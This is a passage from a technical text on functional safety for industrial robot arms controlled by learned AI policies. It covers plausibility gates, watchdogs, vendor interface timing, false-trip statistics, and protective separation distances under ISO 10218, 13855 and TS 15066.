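That is 100 times the upper end of the PL d range. Bringing the rate down to $10^{-6}$ per hour would require the AI to miss no more than one person in 10,000. A developer would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss to show this with 95 per cent confidence, and might have to repeat the tests after changing the network or moving a camera. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those sampled.

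ISO 13849 requires that conventional muting not weaken the safety function it suspends. An AI system that can mute a protective stop by itself is therefore at usage level A1 of ISO/IEC TR 5469. If its developers cannot show the required integrity, they have to restrict the system to making protection stricter, without the ability to relax or mute it.

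## Watchdogs and plausibility checks on commanded motion

A safety controller reacts to a bad setpoint only after the arm has begun to follow it. Developers can catch many bad setpoints earlier with a gate, a small program between the policy and the motion controller that checks each command before passing it on. The gate contains no neural network, so a tester can verify every rule in it. But most gates run on computers that are not safety-rated, which limits how far anyone can rely on them to protect people.

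The gate should not share a computer with the policy, because one crash or overload could then disable both. Driver support can also require separate computers. The Franka Research 3, a research arm, accepts a command every millisecond from an outside computer. Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2025) prescribes a real-time version of Linux for that computer and notes that this version does not support NVIDIA's binary drivers. A developer who follows the manual therefore needs a separate computer for the GPU, and the gate can run on the one that sends commands.

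### Eight checks in order

A gate can respond to a bad command by holding the last accepted setpoint, interpolating across a short gap, braking the arm through the motion controller, or requesting a protective stop from the safety controller. Holding the last setpoint works for joint position commands because the arm comes to rest at that position. Repeating the last joint velocity would keep the arm moving, so a gate for velocity commands has to reduce the velocity to zero.

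| Check | Fault it catches | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message integrity | Altered data, wrong length or wrong sender | Discard the message and treat it as missing |
| 2. Sequence number | Lost, repeated or reordered messages | Discard old ones; interpolate across a short gap |
| 3. Age | Slow inference, network delay or a frozen camera | Hold briefly, then brake |
| 4. Valid numbers | NaN, infinities or a missing joint value | Reject the whole command and brake |
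| 5. Position range | An angle the joint cannot or must not reach | Reject and brake |
| 6. Velocity, acceleration and jerk | Jumps between action chunks, or an angle that a GPU fault has set to zero | Interpolate if the jump is small; otherwise brake |
| 7. Predicted workspace | Permitted joint angles that together put the tool or elbow out of bounds | Brake before the boundary |
| 8. Agreement with measured motion | A collision, a wrong payload or a joint that does not follow | Request a protective stop |

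The order matters because each check relies on data the earlier ones have accepted. For example, the check for valid numbers must come before the range check. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects any angle above 170 degrees would let NaN through, although a rule that accepts only angles between −170 and 170 degrees would stop it.

For the sixth check, the gate estimates velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from successive setpoints $q_k$ that arrive $\Delta t$ apart:

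$$v_k = \frac{q_k - q_{k-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad a_k = \frac{v_k - v_{k-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad j_k = \frac{a_k - a_{k-1}}{\Delta t}$$

Each division by the time step amplifies noise. If every joint angle from the policy can be off by up to 0.001 radians in either direction, then at 50 setpoints a second the error can reach 0.1 radians per second in the velocity estimate, 10 radians per second squared in acceleration, and 1,000 radians per second cubed in jerk. A jerk limit applied to raw policy outputs would therefore mostly be triggered by noise.

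Fitting a smooth trajectory first avoids this problem. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) compute the fastest trajectory that passes through the points of an action chunk within the joints' position, velocity, acceleration and jerk limits. Their software then checks the trajectory against the positions of nearby people and objects up to 1,000 times a second. In simulation, the robot completed 69 per cent of runs with this method when contact was forbidden and 72 per cent when gentle contact was allowed. When the software planned a separate movement for each action instead, the robot completed 41 and 44 per cent.

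Because the policy outputs actions in chunks, the gate also receives future commands, which the safety controller lacks. If the robot will execute 25 actions at 50 per second, the gate can calculate where the tool and elbow will be over the next half second and reject the chunk before the arm approaches a boundary.

The last check has to allow for normal lag. If the arm follows its setpoints a tenth of a second late, a joint turning at 60 degrees per second is 6 degrees behind even when nothing is wrong. If the gate compares the measured angle with the current setpoint, its threshold has to exceed 6 degrees, and a slow-moving arm could push against an obstacle for some time before the error reaches that threshold. Comparing the measured angle with the setpoint from a tenth of a second earlier allows a much tighter threshold.

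### Watchdogs and fresh inferences

The gate cannot check a command that never arrives, so it also needs a watchdog. There are three common types:

- **Timeout watchdog:** a timer that each message resets. If no message arrives in time, the timer runs out and the arm brakes. It detects a crash or a hang.
- **Windowed watchdog:** a timer that also trips when a message arrives too early. It detects a program stuck in a fast loop that sends the same message over and over.
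- **Challenge-response watchdog:** a device that sends a changing number and expects a correctly calculated answer. It detects a program that still sends regular messages but no longer runs the calculation behind the answer.

A heartbeat message shows only that the part of the program sending it is running. Many robot programs have one thread for communication and another for the neural network. If the neural network's thread hangs, the communication thread can keep sending heartbeats and repeating the last setpoint. NVIDIA lists heartbeats "at various layers" among the safety features of IGX Thor. These can help identify which layer has stopped, but even a heartbeat from every layer would not show that the policy has processed a new image.

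The camera can attach a number and a capture time to each image, and the policy program can copy both into the resulting action chunk. The gate then checks that the number has increased and that the image is recent enough. This catches a hung network and most frozen cameras, but not a programming error that attaches the newest image number to an old result.

A stronger challenge is to send the network a stored test image periodically and compare its output with a known answer. Policies that start from random noise would need the same noise each time. The test would also reveal some permanent GPU defects, but it takes up one inference and does not check the live camera.

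The gate needs separate age limits for messages and images. If setpoints should arrive every 20 milliseconds, a message that is 100 milliseconds late indicates a fault. An image can be much older in normal use. If inference takes 100 milliseconds and the robot then executes 500 milliseconds of actions, the last action relies on an image that is 600 milliseconds old. A tool moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 150 millimetres in that time.

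### Franka's one-millisecond interface

According to Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements*, the network round trip, the outside computer's calculation and the robot's own processing must together take less than a millisecond. If they take longer, the robot drops the command. If a motion command is missing, the robot calculates the next point itself using constant acceleration. If a torque command is missing, it reuses the last torques. After about 20 missing commands in a row, or 20 milliseconds, the robot stops with a communication error.

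The arm moves only a short distance in that time. A joint turning at one radian per second and accelerating at 10 radians per second squared would turn another 0.022 radians, which moves a tool 0.8 metres from the joint by about 18 millimetres. The joint would also speed up by a fifth. If the lost commands were meant to slow the joint, the first command to get through would require a sudden drop in speed, which the robot may reject as a discontinuity. Franka Robotics lists packet loss as a cause of discontinuity errors, so technicians should test the network before looking for a fault in the policy.

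*Struct Errors*, documentation for Franka's software library hosted by the Robot Operating System (ROS) project, lists 41 error flags. Several correspond to checks in the gate, including those for joint limits, excessive velocity, jumps in velocity or acceleration, invalid poses and predicted self-collision. These errors protect the arm and often stop it before anything goes wrong, but they are ordinary controller errors with no Performance Level.

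TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 117181 0001 Rev. 03* covers the safety functions of the Franka Research 3 arm to PL d with Category 3, and the manual lists monitored limits on tool position and tool speed at that level. But the manual warns that, in version 5.6.0 of the robot's software, users cannot control the arm through the one-millisecond interface while tool-position, tool-speed or joint-position monitoring is active.

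A developer who connects a learned policy through this interface therefore loses the certified speed and workspace limits. The ordinary velocity errors and collision detection remain, but the outside program can set the collision thresholds, as it does in the manual's example. The emergency stop and other safety inputs keep their PL d rating. An integrator could connect a light curtain to one of those inputs to keep people outside while the arm moves, but could not cite the certificate to justify letting them work beside it.

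### Universal Robots' servo commands

Developers often stream joint positions to Universal Robots arms with the servoj command. Universal Robots' *ServoJ command* (2021) recommends sending a new setpoint in every time step, which is 2 milliseconds on e-Series arms. A policy that sends 50 setpoints a second supplies only one for every ten steps. The gate or another program has to supply the other nine, because infrequent or noisy targets can make the arm vibrate.

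Universal Robots' *Trajectory improvements for servoj()* explains that late setpoints make the motion slow and jerky because the arm slows down near each target before the next one arrives. If setpoints arrive too fast, the robot may skip some. The controller can also slow the arm to stay within hardware or safety limits, so a 2-millisecond step takes 4 milliseconds at half speed.

Buffering setpoints prevents skipping but can make them dangerously old. Universal Robots' sample program has room for 1,000 setpoints. If the policy side sends 500 a second while the arm executes 250, the buffer fills in four seconds. A setpoint at the back then waits four seconds to be executed, so the arm could be moving according to where people stood more than four seconds ago. The sample reports the lag to the outside computer so that the computer can send setpoints more slowly. A gate should also check each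 setpoint's age when the arm executes it, because a check on arrival would miss the wait in the buffer.

The policy computer can send setpoints to the robot controller through registers, which are memory cells that both computers can access. Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* (2019) states that these inputs keep the last value they received. If the policy computer crashes, the robot program keeps reading the last setpoint as if it were new. The sample program therefore also reads a counter and ends if the counter has not increased for four seconds.

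The sample also ends if a setpoint is too far from the measured joint angles, but it reads the permitted distance from the same outside computer that sends the setpoints. A faulty program on that computer could send a distance so large that the check would never trip. Storing the limit on the robot would prevent this.

The open-source driver for these arms has a similar weakness. According to ROS's *ReverseInterface*, each command includes how long the robot should wait for the next one. ROS's *Class RobotReceiveTimeout* gives a default timeout of 20 milliseconds and a way to turn it off. A policy that sends exactly 50 commands a second would have no margin at the default, so a developer might be tempted to turn the timeout off. With a timeout of 200 milliseconds, a tool moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel up to 50 millimetres before the timeout expired.

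| Event | Franka Research 3, one-millisecond interface | Universal Robots, servoj | Safety-rated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late setpoint | Drops it and extrapolates, or reuses the last torques | Slower, jerky motion | No |
| Long silence | Stops after about 20 milliseconds | Depends on the program; the sample ends after four seconds | No |
| Sudden jump | Stops with a discontinuity error | Slows the motion; the sample ends if the jump is too large | No |
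| Tool too fast | Stops with a velocity error | Slows the motion first; a safety function stops the arm if the limit is still exceeded | Only the Universal Robots safety function |

A stop called "protective" is not necessarily safety-rated. Universal Robots uses the term "protective stop" when the robot stops because a joint has strayed too far from its commanded position or the controller has detected a collision. The RTDE guide gives no Performance Level for either check, so an integrator should not count these checks as safety functions unless they appear in the company's table of rated functions.

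### How often a gate stops the arm by mistake

A gate that checks every setpoint has many opportunities to be wrong. If it wrongly rejects one setpoint in 100,000 and the policy sends 50 a second, the average time between false trips is

$$\frac{1}{50 \times 10^{-5}} = 2{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 33 minutes. An arm working day and night would stop 43 times a day for no reason, and staff would soon look for a way to disable the gate.

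The usual remedy is to stop only after several rejections in a row. Until then, the gate still blocks every rejected setpoint and holds or interpolates instead. If false rejections are independent with probability $p$, requiring $m$ in a row gives about $50\,p^m$ false stops per second and delays each stop by $(m-1) \times 20$ milliseconds.

In practice, false rejections tend to come in bursts, because network congestion or a noisy encoder usually affects several setpoints. The last column assumes that one setpoint in 100,000 starts a burst and that each false rejection has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

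| Rejections in a row | Added delay | Time between false trips, independent errors | Time between false trips, errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 20 milliseconds | 6 years | 67 minutes |
| 3 | 40 milliseconds | 630,000 years | 2.2 hours |
| 5 | 80 milliseconds | Practically never | 8.9 hours |

If errors are independent, requiring a second consecutive rejection before tripping solves the problem of false trips but adds a delay of 20 milliseconds, during which a tool moving at one metre per second travels 20 millimetres. If errors come in bursts, requiring even five rejections in a row leaves about one false trip per shift, so fixing the cause of the bursts is better than waiting longer. Developers should measure how rejections cluster on the real network before choosing how many to require.

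Counting only consecutive rejections also misses a fault that spoils every second setpoint, because such a fault never produces two rejections in a row. Stopping after any three rejections among the last ten setpoints would catch it, and if errors are independent, this rule would cause a false trip only about once in 18,000 years. The number of rejections that triggers a stop can differ between checks. A single NaN justifies braking because a healthy policy program should never output one, but a single late message is normal on many networks.

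### Smooth commands for the wrong object

All eight checks test whether the arm can and may move as commanded (physical plausibility), but not whether the motion makes sense for the task and the scene (semantic plausibility). A policy that misidentifies a gloved hand as the bracket may send fresh, smooth setpoints that stay well inside every limit and lead the gripper to the hand. The gate passes them all because joint angles and timestamps contain no information about what the gripper will close on.

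For a fixed task, an integrator can express part of a motion's meaning as a physical rule. In the bracket example, the gate could let the gripper close only inside the parts bin and open only over the tray. This would prevent the arm from grasping a knife elsewhere on the bench or dropping a bracket on someone's foot, hazards that speed and force limits miss. The rule would not protect a hand inside the bin, and it would not work for a policy that chooses its own tasks, because there would be no fixed bin or tray.

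Runtime failure detectors try to cover the remaining cases by estimating whether the policy is about to fail. A detector can compare successive action chunks where they overlap in time, since frequent changes of plan may signal a failure. This comparison will miss a policy that is consistently wrong and may flag one that switches between two good routes. Other detectors check the policy network's internal activity for signs of failure.

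The attention measure from Park and colleagues' safety filter can serve as a detector of this kind. Its score of 0.89 means that it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed run 89 per cent of the time. The detection rate also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. The following estimates assume that the measurements for successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, and that the policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs.

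| False alarms among successful runs | Failures detected | False alarms in 1,000 runs | Correct alarms in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 10 | 14 |
| 5% | 54% | 48 | 27 |
| 10% | 67% | 95 | 34 |
| 20% | 81% | 190 | 41 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, almost three out of four alarms would be false, and the detector would still miss a third of the failures. At 60 tasks an hour, it would interrupt a successful task about every ten minutes. The detector may still be worthwhile if an alarm only slows the arm or calls an operator, but it is far less reliable than a safety function needs to be.

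Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can control the false-alarm rate. The developer records the detector's highest score in each of $n$ successful runs, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and sets the alarm threshold to the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. On average, no more than a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs will then exceed the threshold, provided they come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The method does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

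Better scores alone would not give these detectors a safety rating because, like the policy, they have no specification to test against. Test results are also limited evidence, since a detector that missed none of 40 failures could still miss up to about 7 per cent in the long run, at 95 per cent confidence. If the detector reads the policy's internal activity, it also shares the policy's camera, GPU and mistakes. Finally, developers usually label runs by whether the task succeeded, even though a successful run can bruise someone and many failed runs harm nobody.

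### When the gate counts towards a safety claim

The gate's physical checks can become safety functions because engineers can specify and test them. To count a check in a safety claim, the integrator needs safety-rated hardware and software to run it, limits that the policy computer cannot change, and a safety-rated path from the gate to the drives. For example, a gate on the IGX Thor safety island could send a stop request through NVIDIA's Edge Safety Link, but the integrator would still have to implement and verify a safety protocol, such as PROFIsafe, on that interface.

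A mathematical proof does not replace these conditions. Römer and colleagues describe their method as provably safe, assuming that errors in measuring objects and following the trajectory stay within known bounds. The proof covers the algorithm, but not how often the computer running it fails or whether the camera's measurement errors stay within those bounds in a dusty workshop.

A safety-rated gate on speed and workspace would often duplicate work, because a conventional safety controller already checks the arm's measured motion. Measured motion is also a better basis for a safety claim because it includes errors that arise after the gate. According to the ROS documentation, high torque commands in free space can make a Universal Robots arm move fast enough to violate its safety settings. A gate that checks torques one at a time might accept every command, but the safety controller would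 still detect the resulting speed. A rated gate is most useful for checks the safety controller lacks, such as a rule for opening the gripper.

An unrated gate only reduces the demand rate on the safety controller. If a policy would exceed the speed limit six times an hour and the gate catches 95 per cent of those commands, the safety controller has to act about once every three hours, so the arm stops less often and its contactors last longer. The integrator still has to choose the safety functions, scanner distances and speed limits as if the gate did not exist, because a software update or a wrong setting could disable it without anyone noticing.

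The gate can also hide a deteriorating policy. If retraining doubles the number of bad setpoints and the gate blocks nearly all of them, the arm may look as reliable as before. Logging every rejection with the policy version and the failed check would reveal the increase before a gate failure allows the bad setpoints to reach the arm.

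## Reaction time and stopping distance

Even a safety controller that never fails needs time to respond to a person, and the arm needs more time to stop. Speed and separation monitoring therefore protects people only if they are far enough away when the stop begins. The required distance depends on delays, brakes and the arm's posture, which is hard to predict under a learned policy.

### The separation formula

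The protective separation distance $S_p$ is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 gave the formula:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is the distance the person walks until the arm is at rest: $v_h (T_r + T_s)$, where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $T_r$ the reaction time and $T_s$ the braking time.
- $S_r$ is the distance the arm travels before it starts to brake: $v_r T_r$, where $v_r$ is the arm's speed towards the person.
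- $S_s$ is the distance the arm travels while braking.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, which allows for the part of the body that gets past a sensor before the sensor responds, such as an arm reaching over a scanner's beam.
- $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ the uncertainty in the robot's.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025 incorporates these formulas. BSI's contents list marks the annex as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it.

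ISO 13855, the general standard for positioning safeguards on machinery, has its own version. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the German automation company, gives the 2024 formula as

$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$K$ is the approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. $T$ is the combined reaction and braking time. $D_{DS}$ replaces the older $C$ and depends on whether someone can reach over, through or under the protective field, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. $Z$ covers the remaining margins, including one for brakes that lose torque.

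This formula has no term for the robot's travel because the integrator measures $S$ from a fixed hazard zone. For a robot arm, that zone has to include everywhere the arm can reach, even while stopping. The 2024 edition adds a dynamic version of the formula, with an extra term for a moving hazard. ISO describes this version as meant for mobile applications. Where the two standards differ, ISO 10218-2 takes precedence for an industrial arm because it covers that type of machine specifically.

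### A worked budget

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds. A horizontal laser scanner detects the person, so the intrusion allowance is 0.85 metres, the smallest that SICK gives for such a scanner. The values for the two position uncertainties are invented.

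| Term | Calculation | Distance | With 0.15 s of extra GPU delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human travel $S_h$ | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 0.88 m |
| Robot travel during reaction $S_r$ | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m | 0.25 m |
| Robot travel while braking $S_s$ | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| **Motion terms** | | **0.89 m** | **1.28 m** |
| Intrusion distance $C$ | | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Uncertainties $Z_d + Z_r$ | | 0.11 m | 0.11 m |
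| **Total** | | **1.85 m** | **2.24 m** |

The person and the arm close the gap at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so every tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance. If the integrator routes person detection through a GPU that adds 0.15 seconds, the required distance grows by 0.39 metres.

If a depth camera could locate hands as well as legs and reduce the intrusion distance from 0.85 to 0.3 metres, the total distance would be shorter despite the GPU delay. The camera, the GPU and the detection software would then all need a safety rating.

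The example also assumes that the arm keeps a constant speed until it brakes, but a policy might be accelerating it. At 5 metres per second squared, the arm would reach 1.5 metres per second by the end of the reaction time. It would then need 0.45 seconds to stop at the same deceleration, and the motion terms would grow from 0.89 to 1.34 metres. Pilz lists possible acceleration among the inputs to the dynamic formula. For a learned policy, the integrator should use the highest speed the safety controller permits, including any overshoot before the speed limit trips, rather than the arm's current speed.

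The walking speed is an assumption too. A person running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the arm stopped, almost twice the 0.64 metres in the budget. If people have reason to run near the robot, the risk assessment has to cover running separately.

A correct budget can also become too small as the robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the braking deceleration falls to 1.2 metres per second squared, and the position uncertainty rises by 10 centimetres. The required separation grows by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase and the slower reaction for 0.156 metres. A person 2 metres away, who had about 10 centimetres to spare under the original values, is now about 86 centimetres too close. The paper recommends checking measurements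 from the running robot against validated limits instead of using them directly in the formula.

### From detection to braking

The reaction time is a sum of delays in different devices. The following figures are invented but add up to the 0.1 seconds used above:

| Stage | Typical | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner registers the person | 40 ms | 60 ms |
| The network delivers the stop message | 4 ms | 16 ms |
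| The safety logic decides to stop | 6 ms | 12 ms |
| The drives and brakes begin to act | 8 ms | 12 ms |
| **Total** | **58 ms** | **100 ms** |

The scanner's delay varies because a person may step into the field just after the beam has passed. The network's maximum delay is the time limit set in the safety protocol. The safety logic runs in fixed cycles, so a message that just misses one cycle waits for the next.

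The reaction-time budget must use the maximum time for each stage because a person may arrive during the slowest response. If it used typical times, the separation would be about 11 centimetres too short whenever every stage took its maximum time.

For a GPU, the gap between typical and worst-case delays can be much larger. The object detector in Agarwal's safety filter took a median of 458 milliseconds to process two camera views on a laptop's integrated GPU, and one run in a hundred took longer than 549 milliseconds. If the detector ran continuously to find people, instead of once before each task, it would exceed 549 milliseconds about once every 46 seconds, and the measurements give no upper limit for those delays.

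Repeated testing does not solve this problem. According to Pilz, an integrator who measures the overall response time takes the highest of ten measurements. That makes sense for a mechanical brake, whose stopping time varies little between tests. But if one response in a hundred is very slow, ten measurements will include no slow responses about 90 per cent of the time. Programs that share a GPU can cause much rarer and longer delays, as described earlier.

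A watchdog outside the GPU can guarantee a maximum delay. If it stops the arm whenever the detector has not delivered a fresh result for 150 milliseconds, the reaction-time budget must include the full 150 milliseconds, even if the GPU normally takes 30. A shorter limit reduces the required separation distance but causes more false stops.

### How old the policy's actions are

If the safety path bypasses the policy, the protective budget should not include the policy's computation time. The budget already allows for the arm moving towards the person at full permitted speed until the brakes act, so it is the same whether the command behind that motion is 50 milliseconds or 5 seconds old.

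Policy latency does determine how well the policy itself can avoid people. These are measured times for one inference, with the distance a person walks in that time at 1.6 metres per second:

| Policy and hardware | Inference time | Person's travel |
|---|---|---|
| π0 on an RTX 4090, input processing only | 46 ms | 0.07 m |
| π0.5, shortened, on a laptop's integrated GPU | 177 ms | 0.28 m |
| OpenVLA, speed-optimised, on an A100 | 321 ms | 0.51 m |
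| π0.5, as released, on the same laptop GPU | 343 ms | 0.55 m |
| π0.5, shortened, on the laptop's neural accelerator | 446 ms | 0.71 m |
| π0.5, shortened, on the laptop's main processor | 7,844 ms | 12.6 m |

The π0 and OpenVLA figures come from Black and colleagues' work, described at the start, and the π0.5 figures come from Agarwal. Agarwal shortened the calculation by removing an unused camera slot, reserving less space for text, and halving the number of steps the network takes to refine its actions. In simulated tests with a hazard moving out of the way, these changes lowered task success by about 4 percentage points, but the collision rate with the safety filter on barely changed.

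The age of an action also depends on how the robot alternates between computing and moving. In Agarwal's setup, each inference yields a chunk of ten actions, which the robot executes in half a second. If the robot waits for each inference, it stands still for 177 milliseconds between chunks and moves 74 per cent of the time. The last action of a chunk then ends 677 milliseconds after the camera took the image used to compute it, by which time a person could have walked 1.08 metres. With the released version of π0.5, the robot would move 59 per cent of the time.

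In asynchronous execution, the GPU computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving. On the same hardware, the robot could start a new inference every four actions, or 200 milliseconds. By the time a chunk is ready, its first four actions are out of date, so the robot executes the next four. The last of these ends 400 milliseconds after the image it was based on. This removes the pauses and lets the robot act on more recent images, but it keeps the GPU busy almost 90 per cent of the time, leaving little capacity for other programs. Even when inferences run back to back, the age of the oldest action is always about twice the inference time.

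In the worked budget, the safety controller stops the arm when a person comes within 1.85 metres. For the policy to slow the arm first, its camera has to capture the person up to 1.08 metres farther away, at almost 3 metres from the arm, if the robot waits for each inference. With asynchronous execution, about 2.5 metres is enough. A policy that reacts slowly or sees people only at short range therefore causes more protective stops, but it does not make a person less safe as long as each stop works.

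Legged robots are an exception. In the humanoid that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines, an uncertified balancing policy helps bring the robot to rest, so the policy's delays belong in the budget. The stopping time also depends on where the robot is in its stride. The paper uses the worst stopping time measured to justify where to mount a light curtain, but does not present the resulting distance as a certified separation. The robot may also walk towards the curtain, so the calculation must include both its speed and the person's. An industrial arm avoids both problems because it has a fixed base and its brakes work without the policy.

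### Stopping an arm in an unpredictable posture

An arm takes longer to stop when it moves fast, carries a heavy load or reaches far out. A single joint that turns about a vertical axis shows why. If the joint turns at speed $\omega$ and the brake applies a torque $\tau$, the joint stops after turning through the angle

$$\theta = \frac{I\,\omega^2}{2\tau}$$

Here $I$ is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the arm resists a change in its rotation. A payload of mass $m$ at distance $r$ from the axis adds $m r^2$ to $I$. The tool travels a distance $r\theta$ before it stops.

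The example arm reaches 1.3 metres, with 20 kilograms of moving mass spread evenly along its length and a 10-kilogram payload. The joint turns at up to 2 radians per second, and the brake supplies 100 newton-metres. The last column assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a person walking towards the arm.

| Condition | Braking time | Tool travel while braking | Motion terms of $S_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
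| Full speed, payload and extension | 0.56 s | 0.73 m | 2.05 m |
| Payload reduced to 33% | 0.34 s | 0.44 m | 1.40 m |
| Speed reduced to 33% | 0.19 s | 0.08 m | 0.62 m |
| Extension reduced to 33% | 0.06 s | 0.03 m | 0.37 m |

Folding the arm shortens the stop most, because it reduces both inertia and tool speed. Real arms differ from this model because the gears may not withstand such abrupt braking when the arm is folded, gravity works against the brake when the arm moves down, and several joints usually move at once. Manufacturers therefore measure stopping times and distances instead of relying on a simple formula.

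Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires stopping measurements at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, payload and extension. A manufacturer that tested every combination would measure 27 cases for each joint. The measurements now also cover category 2 stops, in which the motors stay powered.

For a fixed program, an integrator can look up the arm's speed, load and posture at each point where it comes near people. If the arm is always folded at those points, the motion terms in this example are 0.37 metres. Unless the safety controller restricts what a learned policy can do, the integrator has to assume the worst posture, as in the contact calculations, and use 2.05 metres, the value for full speed, payload and extension.

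Joint limits are one such restriction. If they keep the arm from extending beyond 66 per cent of its reach, the motion terms fall to 0.93 metres. The arm then cannot reach more distant objects, even when nobody is near.

A safety function that limits stopping time gives the policy more freedom. The new edition of ISO 10218-1 includes such a function and a similar one for stopping distance, and robots that have them are exempt from the measurements described above. The safety controller repeatedly calculates how long the arm would take to stop from its current speed and posture, and intervenes if the result exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, the example arm must move more slowly when fully extended with its full load, but can use its full joint speed when folded. Whatever the policy commands, the tool cannot exceed 2.6 metres per second, so the motion terms stay below 1.29 metres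 in every posture.

A wrong payload setting makes both this calculation and the force limit unreliable. If the software sets the payload for an empty gripper while the extended arm carries 10 kilograms at full speed, the safety controller calculates a stopping time of 0.23 seconds and lets the motion continue, although the arm would need 0.56 seconds to stop.

### The cost of a fixed distance

A fixed protective field must cover the arm's worst case, so the arm stops for people who are in no danger from its current motion. If the safety controller adjusts the distance to the arm's speed, people can come closer while it moves slowly. With the braking deceleration from the worked budget, the total distance is 1.85 metres at 1 metre per second, 1.45 metres at half that speed and 1.27 metres at a quarter. It never falls below 0.96 metres because the intrusion distance and position uncertainties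 do not depend on speed. With a horizontal scanner, a better sensor would therefore let people work closer to the arm than a further cut in speed would.

A simple way to vary the speed is a linear ramp. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a scanner monitors a protective field inside a larger warning field. The arm runs at full speed when nobody is in either field, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If both edges are in the right place, a linear ramp is slightly stricter than necessary, because the required distance grows faster than the speed. At half speed in the example, the ramp requires 1.49 metres instead of 1.45, which is a small excess for a rule that a tester can check easily.

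The same paper uses a camera to record where people usually stand, then proposes new fields and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. This is a good use for unrated perception because an integrator can verify the proposed fields before the safety controller uses them.

A dynamic distance need not slow production much in practice. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a learning-based factory robot surrounded by invisible stop zones, one sphere around each link, that grow as the robot speeds up. Total production time was 11 per cent longer than it would have been without safety interventions, a smaller increase than with a conventional method that adjusts speed by distance. The software recalculates the zones every 0.1 seconds. A person can walk 16 centimetres in that time, so the interval has to count as part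 of the reaction time.

The cost can be far higher when people are often nearby. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, compared three controllers for a Universal Robots arm in simulations of 15,000 seconds each, with the same recorded human movements. Their baseline solves the separation formula for the arm's speed:

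$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a T_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - a T_r - v_h$$

Here $d$ is the current distance to the person and $a$ is the arm's braking deceleration. The baseline always assumes the person is approaching at 1.6 metres per second. The paper uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a braking deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a $C$ of 0.25 metres. With these values, the arm may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.48 metres away and must stand still at 0.49 metres.

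| Controller | Completed laps | Planned points reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: assumes constant approach | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Predicts the person's motion and may leave the path | 994 | 63% | Not applicable |
| Predicts the person's motion, slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

The third controller completed 19 times as many laps as the baseline. The difference in average speed explains only a factor of about five. Slow recovery after each stop may explain some of the rest, so another implementation of the classical rule might do better.

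The predictive controllers gain much of their advantage by using the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of assuming the worst. If the person is standing still, the arm may approach at 1 metre per second until it is 0.60 metres away, compared with 1.48 metres under the baseline rule. If the person then steps forward, accelerating at 3.2 metres per second squared, and the arm can only brake, they collide after about 0.4 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.34 metres per second. The controller can also pull the arm back, which may prevent the collision, but Parma and colleagues recorded moments in tests on a real arm when it was still moving towards a person who was already too close. They suggest increasing $C$ to compensate, which would give up some of the productivity gain.

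The software also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Repeating the previous command for one cycle does little harm, but a safety-rated calculation would need proof that longer delays cannot occur.

Adapting the distance to the arm is safer than adapting it to a guess about what the person will do next. Rated encoders measure the arm's speed, and physics limits how quickly that speed can change. Thumm and Althoff (2022) take this approach in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. Their policy chooses a new goal about 5 times a second, while separate software checks about 250 times a second that the arm can stop before anyone could reach it. The check allows for a person moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. It covers the exact path the arm is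 about to take, so an unusual arm posture needs no advance planning. Like the proof by Römer and colleagues, theirs holds only while measurement errors stay within known bounds. It also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, and they tested the method in simulation.

According to Thumm and colleagues, methods of this kind let the arm keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away if the system tracks that person continuously. Someone walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in 0.125 seconds. With the 0.15-second GPU delay from the worked budget, they would reach the arm before it began to brake.

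## Backup controllers and safety filters

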